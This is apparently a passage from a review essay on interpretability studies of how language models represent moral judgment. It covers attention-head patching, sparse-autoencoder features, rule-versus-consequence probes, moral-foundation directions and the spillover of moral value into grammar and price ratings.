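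They therefore measured each head's share of the total effect instead of its raw effect. For each pair, they patched one head at a time, then divided the size of that head's effect by the sum of the sizes for all heads. If patching one head changes the score by 0.02 and the changes from all heads add up to 0.40, its share is 5%. If a set of prompts makes every head's effect larger by the same factor, the shares stay the same.

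Choosing heads on moral pairs could also bias the comparison towards moral pairs by accident. To check for this, the researchers chose new heads on half of the moral pairs and tested them on the rest, then did the same with normative pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on moral pairs had 1.04 times as large a share on moral pairs as on normative ones. Heads chosen on normative pairs had almost the same ratio in the other direction, with 1.01 times as large a share on normative pairs as on moral ones.

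#### What the heads do

The original ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral and other normative pairs when the prompt contained "morally" (ratio 1.00, 97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs (0.90, interval 0.84 to 0.96). It was still four to five times the share of ten random heads, so the original heads weren't just responding to the word.

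Replacing the heads' normal output with its average, which erases what is particular to each case, had a similar result. With "morally", this removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better version in moral pairs and 28% in other normative pairs. It also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts in 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test questions, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

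These results favour the second explanation, though even "judgment of conduct" turned out to be too narrow. The heads' share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones. But the descriptive phrases were all about things, so the researchers added 58 about people that involved no right or wrong conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on normative ones. The heads seem to help with judging good or bad more generally, and somewhat more when a person is involved.

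The scoring makes a broad result like this more likely. It combines "good" with "acceptable" and "justified", which belong to different classes of moral judgment in Malle's scheme. A component that serves judgments of wrongness but not general evaluation would be hard to detect with such a score. When models instead chose between "Option A" and "Option B", only about half of them were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets.

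An equal share also doesn't imply that the heads perform the same operation each time. A classifier given their output was 83% accurate at identifying which of the five standards applied. It was equally accurate with the output of ten random heads, which again shows that a successful probe reveals little about a component's function.

#### Features that follow a word

Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, programs that describe a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned list. They had found features that were much more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones, and such features would normally be labeled "moral". On the new pairs, these features were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a real moral case. Without the word "morally", they were barely active even for moral cases.

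Automatic labels for neurons can mislead in the same way. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Dasdan, Shah and colleagues recorded which neurons stood out on 54 moral prompts. About 5% of these neurons had labels related to ethics. The researchers didn't change any neuron's activity to test its effect on the answers. They point out that a neuron can stand out without influencing the answer, and that a small share of ethics-related neurons doesn't mean ethics plays a small part in it.

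#### The small part specific to morality

Models represent which standard applies to a phrase. When the phrase was followed by "is a matter of", all 14 models gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases. In eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers removed or exchanged a direction associated with moral words. This weakened the moral preference by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight and affected other preferences less or not at all.

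A few hundred neurons in four Llama models had a similar effect, but a further test casts doubt on whether they respond mainly to morality. The test used "twins", pairs of scenarios that differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, one twin is driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral matter, and the other is driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly imprudent. Removing the neurons weakened both judgments almost equally, so the neurons seem to respond to seatbelts and danger more than to morality.

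There is fairly good evidence that these models use much of the same machinery for moral judgments as for other evaluations. Specialised machinery could still exist elsewhere, since about three quarters of the moral preference remained when the ten heads were removed. But the researchers looked for it in several ways, and what they found accounted for only a few per cent of the preference.

### Rule questions and consequence questions

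Psychologists often separate judging by rules from judging by outcomes, as Awad and colleagues did when studying views on cutting in line. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) looked for a similar distinction in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It attached one of two questions to short scenarios from existing test sets. The rule version asked whether an act was acceptable "given the social rule" that applied, and the consequence version asked whether it was acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". For each version, "acceptable" was the correct answer in half the cases.

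Shi trained one probe to tell the two kinds of question apart and another to tell acceptable from unacceptable cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the first probe's direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the kind of question and 0.03 with the correct answer. For the second probe's direction, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. This is a double dissociation, since each measure correlates strongly with one distinction and barely correlates with the other. The other two models showed the same pattern.

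This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the kind of question and the correct answer were unrelated by design. A direction with a correlation of 0.90 with one could therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.44 with the other (the square root of 1 − 0.90²). Training would also tend to make each probe ignore the distinction it wasn't trained on. The result is still evidence against a single scale of strictness with rule questions and prohibitions at the same end.

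The first probe may have mainly learned the wording of the questions. On 32 newly written cases, it identified the kind of question 59% of the time, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A search for hand-picked keywords was right 75% of the time. When the prompt suggested neither rules nor consequences, the direction had no detectable relation to the kind of reasoning the model produced.

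Steering along this direction changed verdicts. In ten scenarios, the rule question and the consequence question have opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions there from four to seven. The number of correct answers to the consequence questions stayed at eight, although steering moved the model's probabilities by a similar amount.

Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed both sets of answers. But in the main test, the same push made "acceptable" more likely in all four kinds of case. If the model was nearly undecided about three rule questions and confident about the consequence questions, a general push could have changed only the rule answers. Shi grants that confidence may explain why no consequence answers changed. Ten scenarios are too few to determine whether the push was general.

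Random directions of the same length had a little under half the effect of the chosen one, so part of the shift doesn't depend on what the chosen direction represents. Removing either direction had almost no selective effect, so the model can reach its usual answers without them, perhaps because other parts of it carry the same information. The study gives good evidence that models represent how a question is worded, but little evidence that they have separate processes for reasoning about rules and about consequences.

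### Directions for different moral concerns

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Gray and Schein instead argue that people condemn acts of every kind because they perceive harm in them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for these five concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

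For each moral concern, the researchers averaged the hidden states for about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then tested whether the resulting directions could sort Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, posts with a given label tended to lie further along the matching direction than other posts. For the weakest directions, a randomly chosen post with the label would lie further along than one without it only a little more than 55% of the time.

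Later training changed these directions but did not create them. It made posts about care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B, but made all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. This is compatible with the result for Knobe's stories, because a model could learn the concepts of loyalty and cruelty from ordinary text, while the badness of an outcome could begin to affect its answers about intention only after later training.

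The researchers also steered the models while the models answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose steadily with stronger steering along the direction and fell with steering the opposite way. This result is a best case, because the researchers had chosen the layer for each model by how well steering worked there.

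Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for moral foundations theory over a single dimension of harm. That doesn't follow, because Gray and Schein can agree that betraying a team and injuring a dog are different topics. They claim that people condemn both because they perceive harm in both. A better test would be to remove a direction for perceived harm and check whether the model still condemns disloyalty.

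Other evidence suggests that the concerns are related inside models. The cosine between two directions measures how similar they are, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 between six moral directions in a small model, compared with 0.01 between directions for non-moral properties such as tense and topic. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. This could be morality, or just the emotional charge of concepts like cruelty and betrayal. The study did not test for emotional charge separately.

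### When moral value affects grammar and prices

If a model evaluates different things with shared machinery, one evaluation might affect another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 acts that ranged from terrible to admirable. They wrote each act in four versions with more and more grammatical errors, then asked for separate ratings of morality and grammar. Among people, the two ratings were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05). In several open models they were not:

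| Model | Correlation between its moral and grammar ratings |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.8, although the sentence is grammatically correct. It rated the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.3. The influence ran mostly from morality to grammar, since bad grammar hardly affected the models' moral ratings.

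In a second set of sentences, an object such as a cheap or expensive watch appeared in the background of each act. Many models, including GPT-5.4 nano (*r* = 0.46), gave the object a higher economic value when the act was good. Morality had barely affected GPT-5.4 nano's grammar ratings. The researchers compared the models' valuations with shop prices and did not collect valuations from people, so we can't tell whether people would have made the same mistake. Only the grammar results show a difference between people and models.

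The researchers then changed activity along the moral direction while models rated grammar and prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and grammar ratings became more like people's. Moral information had evidently been interfering with both kinds of rating. How it interfered is less clear, because removing the direction didn't work reliably and the researchers had to reverse it. If moral value were just added to the price, reversing the direction should make objects in good scenes seem too cheap instead of making the ratings more accurate.

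These findings fit well with the shared mechanism in the 14-model study. In that study, Liga and colleagues calculated a direction only from non-moral norms, and it made models evaluate moral, normative and descriptive phrases more favourably. A model can thus identify which standard applies and still give an answer affected by another kind of goodness. This may also explain why several models rated Dr Bauer uniformly favourably, but nobody has tested that.

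The studies disagree more about how separately models represent moral concerns. Yu and colleagues emphasise separate directions for different concerns, while the 14-model study emphasises components that the concerns share. Part of the disagreement disappears if models represent the topics of cases separately but evaluate them all in much the same way. The tasks also differed, with one study measuring answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns and the other measuring verdicts on single acts.

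### From the inside of a model to a comparison with people

Most of these models are small, and researchers looked inside only the freely available ones. The largest had about 70 billion parameters, and much of the causal evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion. Size and training could affect the results. The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested did not confuse grammar with morality, but outsiders can't inspect their hidden states to find out why.

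The tasks are also simpler than the vignettes psychologists use. Liga and colleagues had models complete short phrases, without the usual chat format, and measured only the next word. A model that writes several paragraphs before judging a whistleblower may combine the same components in other ways, or rely on what it wrote earlier.

None of these studies tested the judgment that someone broke a stated rule. A researcher could test it by finding activity in the model that distinguishes visits that defeat the rule's purpose from visits that don't, then copying that activity from the filthy-feet case into the clean-feet case. If the model then judged the clean visitor more strictly, and the same activity also affected its judgment of the muddy bicycle, it would be much harder to argue that the model, like Ben, only copies the nearest past rating. Replacing activity at successive layers might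 also show whether the rule's wording affects the verdict before its purpose does, as for Clara, or at the same time, as for Anna.

Only the probe has a rough counterpart in research on people. Yu and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which different moral concerns activated overlapping regions but produced distinguishable patterns. No method can copy the activity in one small part of a person's brain as she reads about filthy feet and reproduce it as she reads about clean ones. Even if an experiment established that a model judges like Anna, it would not show whether people do.
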